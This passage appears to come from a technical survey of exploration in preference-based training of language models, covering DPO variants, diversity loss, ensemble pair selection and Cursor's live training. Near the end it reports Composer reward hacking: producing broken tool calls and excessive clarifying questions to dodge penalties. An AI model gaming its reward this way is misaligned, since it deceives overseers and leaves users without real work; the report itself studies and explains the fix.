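The paper's algorithm, SpannerSampling, comes close to this limit. It draws many pairs of responses from the reference model and requests judgements only on those whose responses differ in a way that earlier pairs didn't cover. The number of judged pairs stays bounded however many pairs it draws. It then uses what it has learned to filter further samples from the reference model. After training, the finished system can also need about C samples for each answer, which means hundreds of drafts per reply when C is 518.

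Generating extra drafts is still worthwhile when human judgements are the scarce resource. It also suits a live service because users never see the discarded drafts, though they may have to wait while the model generates them.

Exploring token by token can reduce computing time. Suppose a good answer has 20 tokens and the reference model picks the right token half the time at each step. It produces the whole answer about once in a million samples, but a learner that could explore one token at a time would need only about two tries per token. Foster and colleagues proved that computing time can depend on how well the reference model covers individual tokens rather than whole answers, provided that the best policy has a suitable token-by-token form.

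All of these methods still need a reference model that sometimes gives good answers. Foster and colleagues cite several studies in which pre-trained models had good coverage on the tasks tested. Those results are encouraging for passive exploration too, but coverage can change during training.

### Does preference training use up the variety?

The formula for the optimal policy suggests that preference training will narrow a model's output. The formula divides rewards by β, so when β is small, a slightly preferred response becomes nearly certain.

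Suppose two kinds of answer are equally good and the reference model gives each half the time. After 400 comparisons between them, one kind has won 210. A split at least this uneven happens by luck about a third of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula converts this split into a reward difference of 0.1. With β at 0.02, the learner then gives the winning kind 99.3% of the time.

Before this update, half of the pairs contained one answer of each kind. If the learner draws both responses from the new policy, only about one pair in 75 contains both kinds, so the evidence that could correct the mistake arrives almost 40 times more slowly. Xie and colleagues note that drawing both responses from the current model can fail in this way when β is small, even if the reference model has good coverage. If one response in each pair comes from the reference model instead, as in Wu and colleagues' algorithm,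 half of the pairs still contain both kinds.

Preference data may also narrow a model's output. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) predicts that DPO will have this effect because the data has a "typicality bias", meaning that judges tend to favour text that feels familiar. An unusual answer would then lose comparisons partly because it is unusual.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) report the most detailed recent measurements in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They studied Olmo 3, a family of language models whose developers released versions saved after each training stage. For each prompt in 15 tasks, they generated 16 responses and used another model to measure how much these differed in meaning.

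The Think models learned to reason at length before answering, while the Instruct models learned to answer directly. Both went through fine-tuning on example answers, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows changes in variety as percentages of the base model's variety.

| Line | Example answers | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
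|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

In the first two lines, most of the loss of variety came before any preference training. Karouzos and colleagues link the steep drop in Think to training on example answers from only two other models. Instruct started from the Think model at that stage, and training on examples from a wider range of sources restored some of the variety that Think had lost. The model normally used as the reference for preference training is therefore already much narrower than the base model, and its coverage may be worse.

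DPO removed little variety from Think, which had little left. In Instruct it removed 23 of the remaining 62 points, or more than a third. This is the clearest sign in the study that preference training can reduce a model's exploration, although another language model, not a person, judged some of the preference pairs. On a few mathematics and coding tasks, DPO slightly increased variety.

The content of the responses converged, while their vocabulary stayed as varied as before or became more so. By one measure, 16 responses from the base model amounted to about 3.4 different answers, and 16 from the final models to about 1.8. A developer who checked only for varied wording could easily miss this.

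Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. On a test of short Python programs, 38% of the loss remained when the researchers counted only correct answers, so most of it came from eliminating mistakes. On a test of following formatting instructions, 83% of the loss remained. Stories have no correct answer, but judges preferred the final models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, even though the effective number of different stories had dropped from 6.9 to 2.6.

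Think lost the most variety on a set of prompts about contested topics (78%) and a test of truthfulness (79%). The loss on contested topics is a particular concern for learning from feedback, because people disagree about these topics and the system needs to try several kinds of answer to find out who prefers which.

Researchers disagree about which training stage reduces variety most and how much the loss matters. Karouzos and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kirk and others, which found that RLHF reduced variety both among answers to one prompt and across prompts, and a 2025 study by Peeperkorn and others, which found the steepest drop at the DPO stage. They also cite a 2025 study by Shypula and others, which found that preference-tuned models produced more variety than other models when only high-quality responses were counted. A base model can produce a wide range of responses but few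 good ones, so a model with a narrower range may still explore more usefully.

Raising the sampling temperature, a setting that makes improbable tokens more likely, can't recover the variety that training has removed, according to research cited by Karouzos and colleagues. Developers can instead keep drawing some responses from an earlier, more varied model. If they use paid raters, they would also be paying to label that model's weaker answers. On a live service, some users would get those answers.

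## How can a model choose which answers to ask people about?

A more varied model writes more unusual answers, but many are worse, and each judgement takes the same effort whether or not the learner gains anything from it. Deliberate exploration tries to collect human judgements where they are most useful, in two main ways. Optimistic methods change the training objective so that the model becomes more likely to write answers that might turn out well. Uncertainty-based methods have the model write several drafts for each prompt, then use estimates of the learner's uncertainty about those drafts to pick two for a person to compare.

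### A bonus for hopeful guesses

Xie and colleagues designed XPO (Exploratory Preference Optimization) as a small change to online DPO. In each round the current model writes one response, the reference model writes the other, and a person picks the better one. Training then minimises

α · Σ log π(ỹ) − Σ log σ(β · log[π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − β · log[π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)]).

Both sums run over all the rounds so far. The chosen response is y⁺, the rejected one is y⁻, and ỹ is whichever of the two the reference model wrote. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns a difference in reward into the chance that a response is chosen. The first part is the bonus, and α sets its strength. The second part is the ordinary DPO loss.

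Minimising the bonus term makes responses that the reference model has already supplied less likely and other responses more likely. The DPO loss limits this shift, because a model that favours responses people rejected fits the recorded choices badly.

It isn't obvious that this amounts to optimism. The link comes from the formula for the best policy under the KL penalty, which we can rearrange as

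β · log Z = r(y) − β · log[π(y)/π_ref(y)].

The left side is the highest penalised score that any policy could reach if the rewards r were correct. For a response with a given reward, a lower π(y) therefore implies a higher achievable score. With β at 0.1, halving π(y) raises that score by 0.07. Among models that explain the recorded choices about equally well, the bonus favours the one whose implied rewards give the highest achievable score. If those rewards are correct, the model has found better answers, and if not, the next comparisons tend to reveal the error.

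In the previous section's two-response example, online DPO could stay stuck because the better response almost never appeared. Under XPO, the bonus lowers the probability of the common response after the first round. If the only assumption is that rewards lie between 0 and 1, the most optimistic model gives the rare response almost every time. The next round then compares the rare response with the common one.

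Xie and colleagues proved that XPO finds a near-optimal policy even if the reference model has poor coverage. The number of comparisons it needs depends on how well the best possible sampling distribution could cover the responses of every policy under consideration. With two responses, sampling each half the time gives a coverage coefficient of at most 2, compared with 518 for the reference model when β is 0.02.

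The guarantee has two weaknesses. It assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the objective, which Xie and colleagues expect to become harder as β shrinks. The error bound also contains a factor of exp(2R), where R is the range of the rewards, so the number of comparisons needed grows with exp(4R), which is about 55 when R is 1 and about 5 × 10^8 when R is 5.

### Why optimism is harder with comparisons

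When people score single responses, an optimistic learner corrects its overestimates by trying the responses it overrates and seeing their low scores. A comparison, however, reveals only the difference between two rewards, so two responses that win equally often against each other could both be excellent or both be poor.

An optimistic learner that relies on comparisons needs a baseline against which to estimate how much better a response might be. Li and Yan (2025) showed in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that a badly matched baseline can make optimism harmful. They studied VPO, which Cen and others proposed in 2024. In VPO, the current model writes both responses in each comparison, and the baseline is a fixed mixture of responses.

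The example has one good response with a reward of 1 and two poor ones with rewards of 0. The reference model gives each response a third of the time, while the baseline mostly gives the good one. The first pair leaves out the good response 4 times in 9. When that happens, the learner has no evidence on how the poor responses compare with the good one. The learner favors reward estimates that let it beat the baseline by a wide margin, so it assigns the highest possible reward to at least one poor response and the lowest to the good one.

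The updated model therefore writes almost nothing but the two poor responses, so nearly every new judgement compares one with the other or with a copy of itself. The learner becomes increasingly certain that the two are equally good, but this is irrelevant to the question it needs to answer.

Li and Yan proved that, with probability at least 0.16, this continues for up to

½ · exp(r_max/β) rounds,

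where r_max is the highest reward the learner considers possible. In every one of those rounds the model falls short of the best penalised score by at least ½. With r_max at 1, the failure can last about 11,000 rounds when β is 0.1 and 240 million when β is 0.05. Coverage isn't the problem here, since anyone sampling from the reference model would probably see the good response within a few tries.

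*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) criticises related methods on similar grounds, proving that existing exploration bonuses can fail to be optimistic at all when training includes a KL penalty.

XPO always compares new responses with the reference model's, which avoids Li and Yan's first trap but can lead to another. Suppose the reference model nearly always writes a very poor response with a reward of 0, and the learner has found two much better ones with rewards of 8 and 6. These would beat the poor response 99.97% and 99.75% of the time, so the learner could need thousands of such comparisons to tell which is better. If people compared the two directly, the better one would win 88% of the time.

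Li and Yan proved that a learner in this position can keep treating the two responses as equal for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the reward range, if the reference model rarely writes either one. Their result is weaker than the one for VPO because it guarantees only that this failure has a probability of at least 1 in 64. When the failure does happen, the learner gives each response half the time and loses most of the 2-point difference on half of its answers.

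Their remedy is to change the baseline as the model learns. In each round, the previous version of the model writes one response and the current version writes the other. The learner also measures its optimism against the latest version. In the three-response example, once the model has settled on the two poor responses, they become the baseline. The good response is now the one that might beat the baseline by a wide margin, so the next version favours it, and the next pair contains it and a poor one.

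Under suitable conditions on the reference model, regret then grows as

T^((β+1)/(β+2)),

multiplied by factors that grow only polynomially with the reward range and the number of responses. When β is 0.1, a hundred times as many rounds produce about 11 times the regret. When β is 1, they produce about 22 times. Earlier methods had guarantees that grew more slowly with T, as √T, but with constants exponential in r_max/β. Li and Yan conjecture that a learner can't avoid those constants without accepting the slower rate. Their proof covers a single prompt with a list of unrelated responses, so it doesn't yet apply to text.

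### Finding an opponent of the right strength

The 99.97% and 99.75% win rates are an extreme case of a general problem, which is that lopsided comparisons give very little information about rewards. The curve that turns reward differences into win rates is steep when two responses are evenly matched and almost flat when one is far ahead. An error of one percentage point in an estimated win rate corresponds to an error of 0.04 in the reward difference if the responses are equal, but about 1.5 if one of them has a reward 5 higher.

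*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces SE-POPO, a method based on this observation. It trains the model in stages against an opponent, a fixed model that writes the second response in every pair. The opponent is the reference model in the first stage, and the model trained in the previous stage after that.

Comparisons with a weak opponent can identify responses that are clearly better than its own, even though they can't show which of two excellent responses is better. Each stage therefore improves the rewards by at least a constant amount, and a number of stages roughly equal to the reward range is enough to produce a strong opponent, against which comparisons are close and informative.

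SE-POPO also changes the bonus, basing it on an optimistic estimate of how often the learner could beat the opponent instead of how high its rewards could be. A win rate can't exceed 100%, so estimating a reward far above the opponent's adds little to the bonus.

The number of comparisons in the resulting guarantee grows as the seventh power of the reward range. This is still steep, but for a range of 5 the seventh power is about 78,000, while the exponential factor in XPO's guarantee is about 5 × 10^8. The result shows that exponential dependence on the reward range is not intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model, as Xie and colleagues had thought it was.

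In practice, it made some difference which model wrote the second response. When Chen and colleagues ran DPO for three rounds with the current model writing both responses, the win rate rose from 87.0% after the second round to 91.2% after the third. When the reference model wrote one of the responses, the win rate rose from 86.8% to 89.4%. Following the advice to keep drawing one response from the reference model preserves variety, but the comparisons become less useful as the trained model improves.

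### Keeping track of what people have compared

UCB bases its bonus on how many times it has tried each option, which is useless when nearly every response is new. DEPO, a method from *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), replaces the count with a measure of how thoroughly past comparisons cover the differences between two responses.

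The method first turns each response into a list of 512 numbers, by averaging the language model's internal activations over the response and compressing the result. Subtracting one list from the other gives a vector ψ, which describes how the two responses differ. A matrix V accumulates these vectors from all past comparisons, and the uncertainty about a new pair is proportional to

√(ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ).

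Suppose ψ has length 1 and V starts as the identity matrix. If nobody has compared responses that differ in the direction of ψ, the expression equals 1. After 99 comparisons in exactly this direction, it falls to 0.1. For a single direction, the formula behaves like UCB's bonus, which shrinks with the square root of the number of trials. Under this formula, comparing two short answers also reduces the uncertainty about other pairs that differ in the same way.

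DEPO adds this uncertainty to the predicted advantage inside the training objective, so the model doesn't stop producing kinds of answer too early when few people have judged them. Its guarantee adapts to the data and improves when the comparisons cover many directions. However, the guarantee still contains a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, so it doesn't replace SE-POPO's result.

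Zhang and colleagues compared four methods, each trained for three rounds. POPO is the training procedure that SE-POPO runs within each stage. The first two columns give win rates for an eight-billion-parameter chat model, as judged by a reward model. The other columns give the percentage of programming problems that a coding model solved on the first attempt. The coding model was trained on comparisons decided by running the programs.

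| Method | Similar prompts to training | General prompts | Easy code | Medium code | Hard code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.5 | 91.2 | 57.6 | 14.5 | 8.7 |
| XPO | 72.9 | 91.6 | 58.4 | 15.2 | 9.4 |
| POPO | 73.2 | 92.4 | 58.2 | 15.0 | 9.2 |
| DEPO | 74.1 | 92.8 | 62.5 | 18.8 | 9.7 |

The differences for chat are much smaller than one might expect from the theory. Three rounds leave little time for exploration to improve the model, and the starting model may already produce most of the good answers that the judge can recognise. The larger gains on easy and medium programming problems are encouraging because the tests check whether a program works, so a model can't score well just by matching a judge's preferences.

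Too strong a bonus can also hurt performance. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the bonus, DEPO's win rate on familiar kinds of prompt fell from 74.1% to 72.4%, no better than DPO's. Chen and colleagues found that models trained with XPO or SE-POPO wrote slightly longer answers than those trained with DPO. They attribute this to the bonus, which lowers the probability of the opponent's responses and so favours length as well as novelty.

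### Reward models that disagree

The other family of methods keeps the training objective unchanged and estimates uncertainty directly. A single reward model scores each response but doesn't show how much evidence supports the score. Researchers can get an indication of this from an ensemble of several small networks, called heads, attached to the same language model. Each head starts from different random weights, and all of them learn from people's choices. The heads come to make similar predictions where data are plentiful, but where data are scarce, their predictions still depend on the starting weights and therefore differ.

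This disagreement is different from a close contest between two answers. Suppose ten heads all predict that one haiku has a 50% chance of beating another. People are probably evenly split, and one more judgement would change little. Now suppose that for two other haikus, five heads predict 90% and five predict 10%. The average is again 50%, but a few judgements would show which heads are wrong. The variance of the predictions is 0 for the first pair and 0.16 for the second, so it distinguishes the two cases.

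Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, gave the first substantial demonstration that such estimates could save human feedback on language models. They used Gemini Nano, a small Google model, to write 100 candidate responses to each prompt. A reward model based on the larger Gemini Pro played the part of the human judge. The learner had ten heads and tried four ways of choosing two candidates:

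- passive exploration took two responses at random;
- Boltzmann exploration used a single reward model and favoured responses with high scores;
- infomax took the pair whose predicted outcome varied most between heads;
- double Thompson sampling picked one head at random and took its favourite response, then did the same with another random draw until it had two different responses.

Double Thompson sampling did best. It needed about 3,000 comparisons to match what passive exploration achieved with 30,000. Infomax learned quickly at first but later fell well behind, probably because it selected any uncertain pair, even when both responses were clearly poor. Double Thompson sampling selects only responses that at least one head ranks first.

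One prompt illustrates how tracking uncertainty helps a learner recover from a mistake. The simulated judge preferred one response to another 57.5% of the time, but both Boltzmann exploration and double Thompson sampling at some point favoured the wrong one. Double Thompson sampling kept testing because its ensemble's range of plausible values still included the truth, and it eventually corrected its estimate. Boltzmann exploration had no measure of its uncertainty and never recovered, much like the greedy assistant that settles on style A.

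An ensemble can be useful even if it predicts single choices no better than a single reward model. In these experiments, the two were about equally good at this, but the ensemble was much better at predicting several outcomes jointly. Joint prediction tests whether a learner accounts for how the result of one comparison should change its predictions about another.

Dwaracherla and colleagues kept the language model, Gemini Nano, fixed. The system improved only by choosing better from the model's 100 candidate answers, so it could never give an answer that the model was very unlikely to write.

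### Matching 200,000 choices with 20,000

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, removed that restriction. Their group at Google DeepMind, which overlaps with the one behind the 2024 study, trained Gemma 9B, a nine-billion-parameter model, on 200,000 prompts about subjects such as writing, coding, mathematics and science. The prompts arrived in batches of 64, and a simulated judge made one choice per prompt. They compared four methods:

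| Method | Who writes the responses | How the pair is chosen | When the models update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | the starting model | at random | once, after all the choices |
| Periodic | the latest retrained model | at random | every 400 batches, from scratch |
| Online | the current model | at random from 16 candidates | after every batch |
| Information-directed | the current model | the most uncertain pair of the 16 | after every batch |

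The periodic method collects 25,600 choices between updates, similar to the weekly deliveries of a commercial data contract. The online method updates both the reward model and the language model after each batch of 64 choices, so each batch benefits from the choices in the previous one.

The information-directed method adds 100 heads to the reward model. Each head is the sum of two small networks, one that learns from the choices and one that keeps its random starting weights. The fixed networks keep the heads' predictions different until the data correct for those differences. The heads increase the reward model's size by less than 5%. The method considers all 120 pairs of sixteen candidate answers and selects the pair whose predicted outcome varies most across the heads.

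Choosing two of the sixteen candidate responses at random can easily waste a judgement on two versions of the same answer. For example, one prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral", so the judge's choice showed which answer was right.

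Training after every batch was unstable at first. Performance rose and then collapsed, as it had in earlier online methods. Each response's training signal is the reward model's prediction of how often it would beat the other response, minus ½. If the prediction is 70%, the response gets +0.2 and the other gets −0.2. Asghari and colleagues added a small positive number, the "affirmative nudge", to every signal. With a nudge of 0.02, the signals become +0.22 and −0.18.

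This prevented the collapse. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version of the model also helped, but both gave worse final results. The nudge plausibly works because pushing down a response the model has just written moves probability to responses it hasn't written, most of which are gibberish. The nudge makes the total push on each pair slightly positive.

The team measured success by how often the simulated judge would prefer the trained model's response to the starting model's on 1,000 new prompts. The information-directed method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline training on 200,000.

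### Where the saving comes from

Only part of the tenfold saving comes from deliberate exploration, because the information-directed method also trains online. Offline and online training both use randomly chosen pairs, so comparing them shows the benefit of frequent updates, together with the changes that made those updates stable. Comparing online with information-directed training shows the benefit of choosing pairs deliberately. Asghari and colleagues found large gains in both comparisons.

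Liu and colleagues measured the second step more cleanly. Their system, SEA, also updates a language model online and uses an ensemble to choose pairs, and they compared it with online training on randomly sampled pairs. SEA needed between a fifth and a half as many judgements to reach the same quality, and it kept its advantage in models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. XPO improved slightly on random sampling in the smallest model and not at all in the larger ones, so a proof of efficient exploration does not guarantee a practical gain.

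SEA also needs fewer judgements because it uses its ensemble to label extra pairs. It picks heads at random to do the labelling, and trains the language model on these labels alongside the real ones. The model then writes more of the responses that individual heads rate highly, which gives the learner better candidates to test. When Liu and colleagues kept the language model fixed, as in the 2024 Google study, progress stopped once the reward model had learned what it could about the fixed model's responses.

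Updating the language model may also explain why choosing the most uncertain pair worked so well for Asghari and colleagues, although infomax had faded in the earlier study. As the model improves, fewer of its answers are poor, so the method is less likely to waste a judgement on two bad ones.

All of these savings come from simulations. In Asghari and colleagues' experiment, the judge was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It chose between responses at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula, which the learner's reward model also assumes. The same judge evaluated the results, so a method that learned the judge's quirks quickly would look efficient even if people didn't share them. The comparison between methods is still informative because all four were tested with the same judge, but the size of the saving with real people could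 be quite different.

Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to each method's results and predicted that a million choices would match a billion under offline training. The offline results stop at 200,000 choices, so the prediction extends that curve by a factor of 5,000.

Small errors in the estimated trend would greatly change the projected saving at a million choices. For the saving to grow from tenfold at 20,000 choices to a thousandfold at a million, each doubling of choices for the new method must be worth about 2.2 doublings for offline training. If the true figure were 1.8, the saving at a million choices would be about 230-fold. That would still be enormous, but nobody has yet trained a model on enough choices to test either projection.

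### Good questions can be bad answers

An informative comparison often includes a response that is probably poor. Suppose an ensemble of 100 heads scores three drafts of a reply:

| Draft | Estimated reward |
|---|---|
| Standard | 2 from every head |
| Reworded | 2.2 from half of the heads, 1.8 from the others |
| Unusual | 3 from five heads, 0 from the other 95 |

The unusual draft scores only 0.15 on average, but it might be the best of the three. Comparing it with the standard draft is about seven times as informative as comparing the reworded draft with the standard one, if we measure information by the variance of the predicted outcome.

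SEA has a different rule for each setting, but both rules start by picking a head at random and taking the draft that head scores highest. For a live user, SEA chooses the second draft the same way, with another random head, so that either draft could plausibly be the best. For a paid rater, it chooses the draft whose comparison with the first is most uncertain. In this example, the rule for users includes the unusual draft in about 14% of pairs, and the rule for raters includes it in every pair.

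Liu and colleagues' summarisation experiments, described earlier, support this division. They suggest that pairs of similarly good answers also slow the language model's own learning, because these pairs produce only small updates under DPO.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that a system that chooses questions only by how much information the answers would give may ask ones that are hard to answer, such as whether a very bad result is better than an irrelevant one. A person may take longer over such a question, guess or lose patience, while a simulated judge answers it as easily as any other. The number of comparisons can therefore understate the effort people make. Live users also have to wait while the system writes and scores extra drafts.

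*AERO* (2026) describes a system that tries to save raters' time by asking a judge about only some prompts. If the ensemble's heads disagree about a prompt, the system sends the judge a pair of responses, chosen by much the same rule that SEA uses to choose pairs for raters. For other prompts, the system picks the pair whose label the ensemble predicts most confidently and uses that label.

AERO also discards pairs for which the heads' predictions are, on average, only a small distance from 50%. This removes the two evenly matched haikus but keeps the pair for which some heads predict 90% and others 10%. The filter saves effort when two responses are equally good. It could be a mistake on contested topics, where predictions near 50% may reflect two groups of people who want different things.

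A live service could protect its users with the same kind of routing, giving them the answers that most heads rate highly and sending the risky comparisons to paid raters. But for many requests, only the person who wrote the prompt knows what they needed, so the raters would have to guess.

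## What happens when a language system is trained on its live users?

Most developers of language models train on fixed datasets or paid raters' judgements and release a new model every few months. The company behind Cursor, a code editor with built-in language models, instead trains two of its models on the reactions of the programmers who use them, and its engineers have published unusually detailed accounts of the results. (The product now goes by the name Grok Build, according to Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.)

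### A model that learns when to stay silent

Cursor Tab tries to predict a programmer's next edit. It runs whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Each time, it can show a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key, or show nothing. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) explains how Cursor trains the model to make this choice.

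Suggesting nothing is often the right choice, because a wrong suggestion is distracting and sometimes nothing in the code shows what the programmer will do next. In 2022, a rival tool, GitHub Copilot, used a separate filter that scored each suggestion using 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and blocked any that scored below 15%. Cursor's engineers wanted Tab itself to stop producing bad suggestions, so they trained it with rewards.

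In a simplified version of their scheme, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and silence earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Showing the suggestion therefore has a higher expected reward than showing nothing only when p is above 25%. For any other threshold c, the reward would be 1 − c for an accepted suggestion and −c for a rejected one. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether Tab could then suggest changes elsewhere in the code.

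Cursor trains its Tab model by reinforcement learning on the model's own randomly sampled outputs. The training method, policy gradient, is valid only for outputs from the current version of the model, so each step needs new data from users. Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next step.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If these are relative changes over the same number of requests, programmers accepted only about 1% more suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The benefit was mainly fewer interruptions. If the old acceptance rate was 30%, for example, programmers would have rejected about 49 suggestions for every 70 they rejected before.

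### What Tab can't learn from silence

The reward scheme creates an exploration problem that Jackson and colleagues don't discuss, so the following is analysis rather than a result Cursor has measured. Suppose Tab estimates that programmers would accept a certain kind of suggestion 20% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. The estimated reward for showing the suggestion is −0.05, so Tab shows nothing. It forgoes an average reward of 0.15 on each such request, and it rarely gets the feedback that would correct the estimate, because showing nothing earns 0 whether or not the programmer would have accepted the suggestion.

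If Tab instead overestimates the chance that users will accept a suggestion, it shows the suggestion and soon collects rejections that correct the mistake, as happens with other greedy learners. But a greedy assistant stuck on style A could also return to style B after a run of bad results for A, whereas Tab can't learn to stop staying silent this way because silence never produces a run of bad results.

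Tab's random sampling helps a little. If Tab still shows the suggestion with probability q, the average training update towards showing it is proportional to q(1 − q), so the update is about 25 times smaller when q is 1% than when q is 50%. With 400 million requests a day, Tab may collect many accidental trials for common kinds of edit, but probably very few for rare ones. It may also generalise from similar code where it does make suggestions.

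Cursor could also learn from what programmers type when Tab withholds a suggestion. If their code closely matched the suggestion, that would be good evidence that they would have accepted it. The simplified reward ignores this evidence, which would be incomplete because people sometimes accept code they would not have written themselves.

A more direct solution is to show a small random share of the suggestions that Tab would otherwise withhold. Suppose Cursor ran 100 such trials. If the true acceptance rate is 20%, Cursor would lose 5 points of reward in total. If it is 40%, withholding these suggestions is a mistake, and correcting it would gain 15 points for every 100 later requests. Cursor would miss the mistake if users accepted 25 or fewer of the 100 suggestions, but the chance of that is about one in a thousand.

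### Apple tasting

Learning theorists call this kind of feedback *apple tasting*, because you find out whether an apple is good only by biting into it. *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) defines a learner that accepts or rejects each item and gets feedback only on the items it accepts. Similarly, Tab gets feedback only on the suggestions it shows.

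One-sided feedback slows learning but doesn't make it impossible. *Apple Tasting* (2024) showed that when the correct answers are noisy, the difficulty of the problem depends on the Littlestone dimension, a measure of how complex the possible rules are. This measure also determines whether a learner can succeed with full feedback.

A learner that gets feedback only on the options it tries must sometimes try ones it expects to be bad. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) picks these at random, using an "apple tasting" algorithm by Helmbold and colleagues. Its system had to choose among many types of action, some far more common than others, so it ran the algorithm separately for each type. A coding tool could do the same for each programming language, so that popular languages don't use up all the trials.

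Random tasting can greatly reduce the number of mistakes. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* considers problems in which even the best available rule makes k mistakes over T rounds. For the harder problems that are still learnable, a randomised learner makes about k + √T mistakes, ignoring constants and logarithms, while a learner that never randomises makes about √(kT). If the best rule makes 100 mistakes in a million rounds, these formulas give about 1,100 and 10,000 mistakes respectively.

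*Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) is a theoretical study of learners that choose which item to judge next. Tab can't choose, because the programmer decides what to work on.

### A new version every five hours

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, a model that reads files, runs commands and edits code to complete a whole task. Its main training takes place in simulated coding environments. Engineers can simulate a computer accurately, but simulating the person who gives instructions and reacts to the results is much harder. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how they had added training on live users.

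Cursor trains its model on live users in cycles of about five hours. In each cycle, it collects billions of tokens from people's interactions with the current version, converts their reactions into rewards and updates the model. It then runs a set of tests and releases the new version if nothing important has got worse. The short cycle keeps the data nearly on-policy. Users' reactions are noisy, so each update needs a large batch of them.

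In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, the live-trained model produced these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Response time | −10.3% |

The first two changes are small and involve the kinds of reaction that the training probably rewarded. They suggest that live training works as intended, but they don't show whether Composer would have improved faster by trying riskier answers, because the test compared model versions, not amounts of exploration. Every release is also an experiment on its users, which raises the problems of consent and fairness discussed earlier.

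### Broken commands and unnecessary questions

Composer learned two ways to avoid negative rewards without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the commands it issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns −1 and Composer has a 20% chance of success. An ordinary attempt is then worth −0.6 on average, while a broken call is worth 0 because training discards it. Broken calls could become more common even though training never rewarded them. A plausible explanation is that penalties made ordinary attempts at hard tasks less probable. Broken calls would then have become more probable because they were among the few outputs that were never penalised.

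The second trick Composer learned was to put off risky edits by asking the user for clarification. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it got no penalty for code it didn't write. Asking is useful when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward ever made another question worse than a risky edit. Without a correction, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. This is the opposite of the problem in an earlier example, where a greedy assistant might permanently stop asking questions after some bad luck.

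In both cases, Composer shifted to an action that carried no penalty, as Tab does when it stays silent. Cursor deliberately set the reward for Tab's silence to 0, whereas Composer's safe options resulted accidentally from how Cursor processed the data and defined the reward. Avoiding penalties this way also reduces exploration, because if Composer doesn't attempt a difficult edit, nobody learns whether it would have worked.

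Cursor fixed the first problem by counting broken calls as negative examples, which was straightforward because users never want a broken call. Questions are harder to deal with because a large penalty on all of them would also discourage the useful ones. Cursor noticed the second problem by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and changed the reward until the rate stabilised.

Jackson and colleagues accept that this kind of trick, known as *reward hacking*, is a bigger risk in live training, because the model can exploit any flaw in how the company collects data and calculates rewards. But they argue that it is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Live users are trying to get something done and react badly when they can't, so each attempted trick alerts the company to a flaw it can fix.

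The argument holds for failures that users notice. A broken command is obvious, but a subtle bug may stay in the code for months and count as a success until someone finds it. Even the excess of questions came to light because Cursor was tracking the editing rate. Cursor claims that a higher reward means a better model, but acknowledges that this depends on the reward capturing what users want. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a heavy focus on acceptance rates could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions in Copilot.

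Cursor's later announcement, *Introducing Composer 2.5*, attributes that model's improvement to more training, more complex simulated environments and new learning methods. It doesn't show how much live training contributes.

Longer tasks will also make live training harder. Composer now gets most of its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but Cursor expects future agents to work for several hours before the user returns. Users will react less often, though each reaction will be clearer because they will be judging a finished result. If a task takes more than five hours, Cursor may already have replaced the version that started it, in which case the feedback would no longer be on-policy.

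### Learning from what users say next

Most developers can't release a new model every few hours, but many have records of past conversations, in which users often explain what was wrong with an answer. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* analysed WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT, and used another model to classify the users' messages:

| Type of message | Share |
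|---|---|
| First request | 27.1% |
| New request | 40.4% |
| Another attempt, with feedback or added detail | 26.5% |
| The same request again | 4.8% |
| Praise | 1.25% |

Messages that tried to improve an answer outnumbered praise by about 21 to one. After the fifth turn, they made up 83% of what users wrote.

The researchers developed two ways to train on these conversations. In the first, the model uses the user's follow-up to rewrite its unsatisfactory answer, and DPO then trains it to favor the rewrite over the original. In the second, which doesn't need a follow-up, the model writes 64 answers to a request, and a reward model scores them using a summary of that user's past preferences. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a training pair.

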